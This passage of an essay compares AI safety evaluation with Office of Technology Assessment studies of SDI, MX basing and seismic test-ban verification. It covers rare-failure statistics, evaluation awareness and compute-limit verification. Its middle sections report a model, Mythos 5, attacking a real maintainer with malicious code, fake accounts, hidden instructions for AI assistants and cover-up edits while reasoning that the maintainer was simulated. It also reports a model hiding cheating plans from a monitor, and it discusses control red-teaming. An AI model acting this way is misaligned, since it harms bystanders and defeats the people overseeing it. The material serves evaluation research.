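Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that answers each question correctly 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get four in a row right about 89 percent of the time and 100 in a row about 5 percent of the time. The drop matters most for agents, which may take hundreds of steps to finish a job, although they can correct some of their mistakes.

The exam probably overstates how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception also accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. A safety evaluator can't assume that the same gap applies to, for example, a model's willingness to deceive its user. But the exam shows that a model can score almost perfectly on a single try and still be unreliable.

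The failures that safety evaluators worry about may be very rare. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in one task out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss this 99 percent of the time, while a company that ran a million such tasks a day could expect about ten harmful acts daily. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, which is possible with short questions but very expensive with realistic agent tasks. In the AISI exercises, Claude Opus 4.8 usually filled its working memory of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) before the end of a run. Järviniemi and colleagues based their attack rates on 200 to 500 runs per model.

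GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the 500 runs, but a clean record of that size can establish little. If the runs were independent, it would exclude a failure rate above 0.6 percent. The runs were five repetitions of the same 100 scenarios, however, and if the repetitions added nothing new, the limit would be about 3 percent. GPT-5.5 also mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, rather than the harm it might do or the limits of its task, so it might well have gone further if attacking had been easier.

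### Models that recognize tests

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. Each model read a transcript and then answered a few closed questions, such as whether the conversation probably came from a benchmark or from a live product. The transcript's score was the fraction of answers that identified it as a test. Because different questions worked best for different models, the researchers chose up to five for each model from a list of 20.

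They summarized the results with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best. Several newer models have come out since, so 0.89 may no longer be the top of the range.

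These models were good at ranking transcripts but often mistook real ones for tests. In a smaller experiment, six models judged real coding sessions, and about half of their answers called the sessions tests. The answers depended heavily on which model had written the replies, and all six were more likely to classify a session as real if Claude Opus 4.5 had written them.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to identify one unprompted. That seems reasonable if the model answers honestly, which they could not check. The question may also suggest to the model that it is being tested. Their real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

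Evaluation awareness could greatly distort a test result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90 percent of tests. If it misbehaves in 10 percent of the remaining tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of only 1 percent. Running more of the same tests would make that estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate. Tests can also overstate misbehavior, if a model misbehaves because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters.

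Evaluators already have to deal with models that may know they are being tested. Anthropic reported that during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 percent to 80 percent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. UK AISI reported that two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that they had behaved differently because they knew about the test.

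### The AISI incident

In July 2026 AISI saw a model make the opposite mistake and treat a real person as part of a test. Anthropic offers the model, Claude Mythos 5, only by invitation, for defensive security work. AISI had given it a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a practice network and retrieving a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately turned internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

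In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and planted hidden instructions meant to trick AI coding assistants. Scientific American reported that, when challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concluded that the attack caused no real-world harm.

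Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was not at all surprised that agents attacked real targets under those conditions. AISI said the conditions did not reflect how customers use Mythos 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Both points are fair, since AISI had asked a model with no cyber safeguards to hack something and had left its internet access open. But they don't explain why the model targeted a bystander, or whether it would have stopped if it had known the bystander was real.

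Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tried to answer the second of these questions by replaying the incident. When a long task outgrows a model's working memory, software replaces the history with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers started the replay at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and they rewrote the summary. They first removed words such as "persona" that wrongly described real people as simulated. Then they added up to 16 hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. A simulator with no internet connection responded to the model's later actions, so the replay put nobody at risk.

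The added statements did not reduce the attacks. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 statements in place. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, about four statements were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. When they then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. An instruction in a summary is weaker than one from the user or the developer, as the researchers acknowledge, so a clearer order might have worked better.

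Most of the other models in the replay also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

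Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude to write code. Another was that the computer's clock showed 2026, but Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026. Every bad reason the researchers catalogued favored continuing the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they had no detailed information about the training.

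This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on questioning a model. An evaluator who asked Mythos 5 whether it would be wrong to attack a real maintainer would often have got the right answer but learned very little about what the model did in the middle of a long task.

### Why newer models did better

AISI ran the 100 simulated exercises to find out whether the July attack was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, more than any other model. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent, or one run in 300, and Opus 5.5 never did.

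According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they can't tell. In the exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. The newer models also usually said they stopped because of harm or the limits of their task, which is a better sign than GPT-5.5 citing practical obstacles. But a model that suspected a test of its ethics might give the same reasons. The improvement from 60 percent to 0.3 percent is so large that better training probably accounts for some of it, but it's impossible to tell from the exercises how much.

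GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89 percent of runs, its output correctly described its tool results as fabricated, so it may have attacked because it treated the attack as harmless.

AISI's researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This advice is sensible because Mythos 5 said in July that it was in a simulation and was wrong. OpenAI has also found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, which consisted of real work.

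### What real use can add

Developers can reply that the resemblance between tests and real use matters less if they can monitor the use itself. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. Probes first read a model's internal activity, then a second model reviews what the first one did, and finally AI agents investigate suspicious cases and people respond to them. In September 2026, OpenAI also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior it had observed over the previous six months.

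There can be an enormous amount of this kind of evidence, and OTA had nothing comparable for SDI. After the break-ins during its hacking tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

Records of real use can also make tests more realistic. In a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2025, the tester takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that this does not remove every clue that the conversation is a test. Even when they replaced the last nine messages, the style of the model that had written the rest still affected whether other models took the conversation for a test.

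Deployment data are most useful for finding common problems in models already in wide use. They are much less useful for a new model, or for an old one with new tools, because they were collected under different conditions. They also reveal a problem only if a monitor detects it. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in one of the earlier break-ins, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. The company's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set of tests that turned out to have internet access. Because the developer holds the data, an outside evaluator sees only what the company chooses to share.

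Staged release solves some of this by letting a developer learn from a small group of users before releasing a model to everyone. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos 5 by invitation only and gives the general public a sibling model, Fable 5, with built-in cyber safeguards. If something goes wrong, the developer can withdraw the model or restore the old one, much as telephone engineers could with a bad switch. But staged release protects ordinary users from an untried model better than it protects bystanders, because the earliest stages are not necessarily the safest. The attacks on Hugging Face and on the software maintainer both took place during tests, and the people they affected had not agreed to take part in any stage.

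Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help most with evaluation awareness, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that in all six models it covers, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. A classifier with that score still makes many errors, and it may partly be detecting differences in wording rather than anything like a belief about being tested.

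Other researchers have altered the internal activity associated with models' awareness of tests, which changed how safely the models behaved. An evaluator could suppress that activity in Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 and run AISI's 100 exercises again. If the attacks returned, awareness would be the more likely explanation for the improvement; otherwise, better training would be. The method is still imprecise, because suppressing one kind of activity may disturb others, and it requires access to a model's internals that developers rarely give to outsiders.

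## Allowing for an opponent who adapts

Even a realistic test shows only how a system performs against the attacks its testers thought of, and the Soviet Union would have had years to prepare others. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment therefore asked two separate technical questions about SDI: whether engineers could scale up the components and combine them into effective weapons, and whether those weapons would work against a determined Soviet effort to counter them.

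OTA had already worked this way in its 1981 study of where to put the MX missile.

### Shelters against warheads

By 1981 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union could destroy perhaps 90 percent of U.S. land-based missiles in a surprise attack, or would be able to within a few years. DSIAC's *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, a retrospective from a Defense Department information center, describes President Carter's plan to protect the MX missile by hiding it. The Air Force would have moved 200 missiles at random among 4,600 shelters spaced about a mile apart in Nevada and Utah. Soviet planners who didn't know which shelters held missiles would have had to attack every shelter.

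Some simple arithmetic shows how much this depended on the number of Soviet warheads. Suppose that each warhead reliably destroys one shelter. If M missiles hide among S shelters and the attacker has W warheads, the average number of missiles that survive is

M × (1 − W/S)

as long as W is no larger than S. An attack with 2,300 warheads would leave about 100 of the 200 missiles, and one with 4,600 would leave none. To keep 100 missiles after the larger attack, the United States would have needed 9,200 shelters, or 6,900 if it also bought another 100 missiles.

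The study's chapter *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* used this logic to conclude that the United States could not stop building shelters until they outnumbered the Soviet warheads that threatened them. The Soviet Union would have a strong incentive to add warheads, and might find it hard to stop without clear evidence that the Americans had stopped building shelters. Soviet negotiators would also be able to ask for other concessions in return for a limit on warheads, because the United States would value that limit so highly.

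GAO also found that without limits on Soviet warheads, the MX might need more shelters, its own missile defense, or both. But the 1972 treaty on missile defenses banned the low-altitude interceptors the Air Force had in mind. OTA pointed out that if the treaty lapsed, the Soviet Union could build defenses too, and the United States might then need many more warheads to get through them.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981) found five ways of basing the missile that seemed feasible and offered reasonable prospects of survival, though all had serious drawbacks. Putting the MX on small submarines or aircraft would not have given the Soviet Union the same reason to build more warheads. OTA would have missed this difference if it had compared the options only against the existing Soviet force.

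Medalia (1981) reviewed the same choices for the Congressional Research Service in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*. He reported that the leading contender by September 1981 was a smaller scheme of 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters, even though it was very unlikely to survive a determined attack. The Soviet Union would have needed only 1,000 reliable warheads, or 2,000 if it aimed two at each shelter in case one failed. President Reagan dropped the shelters that October, and the Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles in existing silos.

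Some critics thought everyone in this debate overestimated Soviet planners. As Medalia summarized their case, neither side had ever fired a long-range missile over the North Pole, where unmeasured variations in gravity might throw warheads off course. The first explosions could disable the warheads that followed, so the attackers would have to time thousands of arrivals precisely. They could never test the whole attack, yet it would have to work almost perfectly the first time. OTA later raised much the same problem about SDI's software.

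The Air Force answered that 20 years of measurements had made the errors small. The better reply was that the United States should not count on Soviet planners making mistakes to protect its missiles. Deterrence depended on whether Soviet leaders believed an attack would succeed, and American doubts about Soviet competence would not have changed that belief.

The assumption of a capable opponent could support the case for new weapons as well as weaken it. It was the main reason for seeking a new way to base the MX missile, and a few years later it became one of the main reasons to doubt SDI.

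### Defending the least-attacked targets first

SDIO proposed a way for a small defense to get the most out of its interceptors, which it called adaptive preferential defense. Orbiting weapons would first destroy some of the rising missiles, more or less at random. Computers would then work out where the remaining warheads were heading, and ground-based rockets would protect the targets with the fewest warheads coming at them.

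The Office of Technology Assessment illustrated it in 1988 with a hypothetical attack by 2,000 warheads on 1,000 targets. Half the targets face one warhead each and the other half face three. The defense has 1,000 interceptors that never miss.

If the defense fires at random, each warhead has a 50 percent chance of getting through. A target facing one warhead survives half the time, so about 250 of those 500 targets survive. A target facing three warheads survives only if the defense stops all three, which happens one time in eight, so about 62 of those 500 survive. In total, about 312 targets survive.

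If the defense instead protects the least-attacked targets first, it uses 500 interceptors to save all 500 targets that face a single warhead. The other 500 interceptors, at three per target, save another 166. The same number of interceptors now saves 666 targets, more than twice as many as before.

OTA accepted the arithmetic but warned that the tactic might fail if the sensors could not tell warheads from decoys, or if warheads could change course on their way down. It gave no figures for these cases, but its example is easy to extend:

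| What the defense faces | Targets saved out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The original attack, with random interception | 312 |
| The original attack, defending the least-attacked first | 666 |
| Two perfect decoys beside each lone warhead | 333 |
| Nine perfect decoys beside every warhead | 100 |
| Warheads that can switch targets after the interceptors have fired | 312 |

In the third row, every target seems to face three warheads. The Soviet Union could create this impression with just 1,000 decoys, provided that they fooled the sensors completely. The defense can then no longer tell which targets it could save with the fewest interceptors, and it can fully protect only 333. In the last row, the defense doesn't know where any warhead will land, so it can do no better than fire at random.

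A Soviet planner who knew about the tactic could also have spread the warheads evenly. With two aimed at every target and all of them getting through the first layer, the defense would save 500 targets. SDIO was counting on its orbiting weapons to make the attack uneven again, so the tactic depended on those weapons surviving. The tactic also suited only targets like missile silos, which were numerous enough that the country could lose some. It would not work for a city, which would be lost even if the defense saved a third of the aimpoints in it.

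SDIO's analysts had concluded that a first-phase system using this tactic could protect a useful fraction of selected targets against the attack they expected in the mid-1990s. That may have been right, but OTA found that very little SDI money had gone into designing, building and testing decoys, work that SDIO needed to find out what a better attack would look like.

OTA did limit what its imaginary opponent could do. A faster-burning missile carries less, so if the Soviet Union had chosen speed, it would have had less weight to spare for good decoys, and the defense could have told decoys from warheads more easily. OTA also asked what Soviet engineers could plausibly have ready by a given date. Without limits like these, an assessor can defeat any defense on paper by giving the opponent every advantage at once.

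### Attacks on the defense itself

Congress had asked whether SDI could survive an attack by an opponent with comparable technology. OTA answered in Findings 4 to 6 of its 1988 report, but it had to summarize those findings for the public without the supporting chapters on countermeasures.

Finding 4 dealt mainly with nuclear-armed missiles that the Soviet Union could launch from the ground at American satellites. A nuclear explosion in space can disable a satellite from so far away that the missile would need only simple guidance. The Soviet Union had deployed fast, nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow more than 15 years earlier, and OTA saw no technical reason why it could not have anti-satellite versions with decoys by the mid-1990s. Large numbers of these could severely degrade the first two phases of SDI. The Soviet Union could also attack while the United States was still deploying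 its satellites, and perhaps prevent it from finishing.

SDIO officials replied that adequate protective measures could counter this threat. Satellites could maneuver, carry shielding, release decoys and shoot back, and a combination of these measures might work even if each would fail alone. OTA agreed that nobody could credibly rule this out, since survival would depend on the details of both sides' weapons and tactics. But nobody had built even a prototype of an interceptor-carrying satellite with these protections, while the Soviet Union could adapt weapons it already knew how to make.

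Finding 5 was about threats based in space, which SDIO had hardly analyzed. SDIO assumed in its studies that American missile defense technology would stay ahead of Soviet technology indefinitely. This was a reasonable forecast in some fields, but the Soviet Union could have stayed behind in missile defense and still threatened the American system. Destroying a satellite on a predictable orbit is easier than destroying a missile that has just taken off, so most of the weapons under study would be able to attack satellites well before they could stop missiles.

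OTA also found that SDIO had failed to study two rival defenses in orbit. The side that shot first might disable the other's defense and keep its own, so the defenses would have made war more likely in a crisis. OTA thought a carefully balanced agreement might prevent this but was unsure whether one was feasible.

In Finding 6, OTA pointed out that protecting the satellites implied American control over parts of space. One popular proposal was to declare zones around the satellites that no Soviet satellite could enter. Its proponents had not analyzed when or how the Soviet Union might challenge these zones.

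SDIO did give countermeasures some attention. Its assistant director for the subject, Keith Taggart, took part in OTA's 1987 workshop on Soviet responses. Officially, SDIO had to show that its defenses would be "cost-effective at the margin," meaning cheaper to maintain than to defeat. This was an excellent standard for a contest with an adaptive opponent, but OTA found that nobody knew how to calculate the ratio of the two costs. OTA also warned that a defense of doubtful long-term value might encourage Soviet leaders to build more weapons instead of negotiating.

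The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so the opponent that OTA and SDIO were arguing about no longer existed by the time the first phase could have been in orbit. OTA's findings on survivability are therefore best read as a list of things SDIO needed to study before Congress could rely on the system. Compiling that list may have been the most useful thing an outsider could do. A sponsor spends most of its effort making its system work and has little incentive to fund research into how a clever enemy might defeat it. An outside assessor can identify ways the enemy might respond, even without the resources to determine who would win.

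### Who the opponent is for AI

AI evaluators have several possible opponents to supply. A malicious user might want a model's help with a cyberattack or a weapon. A rival state might steal a model or try to match it. The model itself might work against its developer's safeguards. They differ from the Soviet planner in ways that affect what an evaluator should assume:

| Opponent | Resources | Practice against the real safeguards | Assumptions an evaluator can state |
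|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet planner | A superpower's | None against the full defense | Weapons feasible by a given date |
| Malicious user | Usually small, but users can share discoveries | Often plenty | Skill, tools and hours of effort |
| Rival state | Very large | Some, in secret | Staff, money and time |
| The model | Its abilities and whatever access it has | Possibly some, in training and testing | Abilities, access and knowledge of the safeguards |

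Evaluators often describe malicious users by their skill. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, for example, set one threshold for a model that could help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat, and a higher threshold for a model that could enable an expert to develop a new threat. These dangers are different, so testing a model with novices provides little evidence of how much it would help experts.

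The effort needed to get around a safeguard is another useful measure. In December 2025 AISI reported on two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around the older model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the newer one. That is a large improvement, but an expert may only have to succeed once if other people can copy the result.

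SDIO's argument that even an uncertain defense could deter an attack is much weaker here, because a malicious user whose request fails can usually try again, at worst after losing an account. But unlike SDIO, developers can watch these attempts and improve the safeguards between them.

A rival state is the closest match to the Soviet planner, because it can prepare patiently and in secret. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, defines five levels of attacker who might try to steal a model's weights. The lowest is roughly one capable person with several days and up to $1,000, and the highest is about 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion. A developer can then say which level its security is meant to withstand, and an evaluator can check that claim without access to intelligence on any particular country. OTA similarly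 examined what Soviet engineers could build, leaving aside intelligence agencies' views of what they would build.

A state may not need to steal a model if it can soon train a comparable one. A developer that says its safeguards keep the overall danger low may be assuming, as SDIO did, that nobody else will catch up. An evaluator should ask the developer to state that assumption in writing, with a date.

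Nobody knows whether the model itself is an opponent. The Soviet Union was clearly hostile, but a model may do harm simply by pursuing a task, as Mythos 5 apparently did in AISI's exercise. A model can also adapt without planning to. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, and penalized it when a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning but continued to cheat, because the training favored whatever the monitor missed.

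One way to handle uncertainty about motives is to assume the worst and test whether the safeguards hold. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues did this in *AI Control* (2023). They had a strong model write programs, which were checked by a weaker, more trusted model and a limited amount of human review. One team designed the checks, and a red team that knew them then instructed the strong model to get harmful code past them. METR's employee at Anthropic had a role similar to the red team's in 2026.

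This is very close to OTA's approach, because the opponent sees the defense before choosing a response. It also lets the evaluator judge the safeguards without first deciding whether the model is trustworthy, which helps when the model may recognize that it is being tested. But the judgment covers only attacks that the red team could find and the model could carry out. A newer model may be better at finding and carrying out attacks, especially if its developer gives it more access, so the evaluator needs to state which abilities and permissions the test assumed and repeat the test when they change.

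## Judging whether an agreement could be verified

A country that signs an arms control agreement may later cheat on it, so the other side needs to know what cheating it could detect. In the late 1980s, members of Congress were debating this question for nuclear testing. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1974 to test no weapon larger than 150 kilotons. A kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 13 kilotons. The Senate had not approved the treaty, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions well enough. Others in Congress wanted a much lower limit or a complete ban. Three committees asked OTA what seismometers, the instruments that record earthquakes, could reveal about nuclear tests.

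The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) separates what a monitoring network can detect from whether that is good enough. Seismologists can estimate how small an explosion a network could detect, and how reliably. But OTA told Congress that nobody could call a treaty verifiable or unverifiable without also making political judgments about what the Soviet Union would gain from a small secret test, what the treaty was worth to the United States, and how much risk Americans would accept.

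OTA compared such a treaty to a rule that keeps two countries on opposite banks of a frozen river. An expert can measure how much weight the ice will bear, but how thin it must be to deter people from crossing depends on how deep the water is and whether the far bank has anything worth taking.

### Catching a secret test

Seismometers can sense extremely small movements, but a signal has to stand out from the shaking caused by wind, ocean waves and rush-hour traffic. In 1985 a group of instruments in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet test of only 0.25 kilotons from 3,800 kilometers away.

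The seismologist must then work out what caused the signal. More than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were too deep, or in too unlikely a place, to be nuclear tests. For the rest, the shape of the signal helps distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward equally in all directions, while an earthquake happens when two blocks of rock slip past each other and usually produces stronger waves along the Earth's surface. Mining explosions are harder to rule out because they push outward too.

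OTA rated seismic networks by the smallest event that at least four stations would detect 90 percent of the time. With stations only outside the Soviet Union, that threshold was about magnitude 3.5, and seismologists could identify 90 percent of events at magnitude 4.0, which corresponds to an explosion of about 1 kt in solid rock. About 180 earthquakes a year on Soviet land were magnitude 4.0 or larger, so about 18 a year would remain unidentified. The Soviet Union could not have counted on a test being among the unidentified events, because it could not know in advance which events the network would fail to identify.

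A cheater could try to muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large enough cavity. The surrounding rock then flexes and springs back, and much less energy escapes as seismic waves. American scientists tested this in a Mississippi salt dome by setting off a 0.38 kt bomb in the cavity left by an earlier 5.3 kt explosion. From this and other experiments, seismologists concluded that a cavity could make the low-frequency waves about 70 times smaller. A muffled 1 kt test would then look like about 15 tons of ordinary explosive in solid rock, and Soviet miners and builders set off hundreds of charges that size every month.

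Muffling has limits. A 5 kt explosion in salt needs a spherical cavity about 86 meters across, and engineers would have to pump in enormous amounts of water for months to dissolve one. The cavity also works much less well at high frequencies, where it reduces the waves by a factor of only about 7, so stations close enough to record those frequencies could catch more. Most experts did not think anyone could plausibly hide a test above 10 kt. OTA's estimates come to this:

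| Stations | Detects an ordinary test of | Identifies an ordinary test of | Can monitor despite muffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only outside the Soviet Union | Under 1 kt | About 1 kt | Above about 10 kt |
| Inside as well | 0.01 to 0.1 kt | Under 1 kt | Above about 5 kt, with strict treaty rules |

Most experts supported the 5 kt figure, but some said 1 kt and others 10 kt. They disagreed about how useful high-frequency signals were and what rules the Soviet Union would accept. The most useful rules would have required advance notice of large mining explosions and allowed inspectors to visit the sites.

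Seismologists had argued for years about whether they could monitor a total ban. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, maintained that they could, even if a cheater took extreme measures. A paper from the Livermore laboratory, *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, called a verifiable total ban "a contradiction in terms" because no technology could rule out very small explosions. Another Livermore article, *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, agreed that some tests might escape identification but left each nation to decide how much risk was acceptable. OTA similarly held that very small tests might always escape, but that a total ban could still be adequately verifiable if its benefits outweighed anything a cheater could learn from such tests. This answers the first Livermore paper well, because no agreement could offer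 absolute assurance.

North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, later supported part of OTA's estimate. Most experts put its yield below 1 kt, and more than 20 stations of an international network detected it. North Korea announced the test, however, so the detection is weak evidence of how well the network would detect a muffled explosion.

### False alarms and missed violations

For a treaty with a size limit, monitors must also estimate the yield, or energy, of each explosion. The Reagan administration said that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150 kt limit. Geology made yields harder to estimate because hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs seismic energy, while cold rock under the main Soviet site transmits it well. A Soviet test therefore looks larger than an identical American one unless seismologists correct for the difference. Even with a correction, the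 best estimates for about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could exceed 150 kt. About as many American tests seemed to exceed the limit when measured by the same methods. OTA concluded that random error could explain the Soviet figures.

A monitor who has to act on such estimates can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is an accusation against a country that kept to the limit, and a missed violation is a failure to accuse one that broke it. The usual figure for the error in 1988 was a "factor of 2", meaning that the true yield would lie between half and twice the estimate 95 percent of the time. Suppose that the errors are random and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that the United States makes an accusation whenever an estimate exceeds a fixed line:

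| Accuse above | False alarm from a legal 150 kt test | Missed violation by a 300 kt test |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kt | 50% | 2.5% |
| 200 kt | 21% | 13% |
| 250 kt | 7% | 30% |
| 300 kt | 2.5% | 50% |

Raising the estimated yield at which a test is judged a violation reduces false accusations but misses more real violations. OTA thought an estimate of about 180 to 190 kt would be needed to conclude that a violation had probably happened, and compared this to police not ticketing drivers who go slightly over the speed limit.

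Better measurement reduces both false alarms and missed violations. If the error shrinks to a factor of 1.3, a line at 200 kt produces false alarms about 2 percent of the time and misses about 0.1 percent of 300 kt tests. OTA thought seismologists could get close to that accuracy if the Soviet Union let them calibrate their instruments with explosions of known size at its test site.

Repeated tests make both detection and false alarms more likely. If a monitor treats any estimate above 250 kt as a violation, and its estimates are uncertain by a factor of 2, a cheater has a 30 percent chance of getting away with one 300 kt test but only about a 3 percent chance of getting away with three. A country that conducts 20 legal tests at 150 kt has nearly an 80 percent chance of triggering at least one false alarm. A sensible monitor would therefore look at the whole pattern of tests before accusing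 anyone.

The Defense Department had told the Senate that a Soviet test measured at 150 kt might, "with 95 percent probability", have been as large as 300 kt. OTA called this misleading. As the first row of the table shows, a 300 kt test would have measured 150 kt or less only about one time in 40. A cheater could exploit a consistent error, such as a wrong correction for geology, but not a random one, because it could not be predicted.

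OTA also noted that the official accuracy standard had tightened. In 1974 the government considered a factor of 2 adequate, but by 1987 it wanted a factor of 1.3. That was the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX, a method the administration favored that used a cable buried near the bomb. OTA objected that the standard should depend on how much harm a violation could do, not on what a favored method could achieve.

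### Missiles and satellites

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990) took the same approach to START. OTA described how to monitor Soviet forces but declined in advance to say whether the treaty was verifiable. It left Congress and the administration to judge whether those forces complied and what to do about a suspected violation.

OTA also listed what the treaty would probably allow. Each side could deploy several thousand more bomber weapons than the nominal limit suggested, because of how the treaty counted them. Each could also produce and store certain missiles, then deploy them if the treaty collapsed. This list helps in judging whether verification is adequate, because a secret stock of missiles adds little danger if a country can legally keep a larger one.

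The Arms Control Association's *Verifying START* argued that both sides would keep forces so large that only large-scale cheating could matter militarily, and that such cheating would be easy to detect. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) gives a similar standard, that the United States should detect a violation in time to respond and offset any threat it creates. The treaty's final text provided for data exchanges, 12 types of on-site inspections and exhibitions, and continuous monitoring at plants that assembled mobile missiles, according to *START* (1991), a summary of its verification rules.

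The Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) 1985 report on anti-satellite weapons compared several possible agreements, from rules about how close satellites could come to one another to a ban on possessing the weapons. A ban on testing in space is easier to monitor than a ban on possession because other countries can observe a test, while a finished weapon can be stored out of sight. In a later study of sea-launched cruise missiles, OTA followed the missile from its first flight tests through deployment and storage, looking at each stage for signs that an inspector could track and for ways to evade detection.

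### What an inspector could count in AI

Applying this approach to AI requires something like the kiloton, a quantity that is both measurable and related to the danger. The usual candidate is training compute. Suppose that two governments agreed to limit the operations in a training run. At the chip speed and usage assumed earlier for a 90-day run, and with about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, a run at the limit would need roughly the following:

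| Limit on operations | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

Satellites and electricity records can reveal a 45-megawatt data center because it has large cooling equipment and a high-capacity grid connection. But 320 chips would fit in an ordinary commercial building. As with nuclear tests, a lower limit is harder to monitor.

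Finding the data center also isn't enough to establish a violation, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and satellite images can't show which they are doing. Legitimate commercial work could therefore hide a forbidden training run, just as tremors from mining explosions could hide a nuclear test.

Akash Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten methods of checking compliance with an AI agreement in 2024. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and whistleblowers, need no cooperation. Others depend on inspections of data centers, chip factories and developers, or on features built into the chips. Developers' own records would be part of the evidence, and domestic audit laws might help by making companies keep better ones. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could one day check whether a company was keeping a promise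 about the pace of its work.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to identify training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and developers would keep a record of the run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that each snapshot matched a declared run. If 1 percent of a country's registered chips took part in a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. To have the same chance of detecting a run on 320 chips out of a million, they would have to check more than 9,000. Sampling registered chips would not detect a run on unregistered ones.

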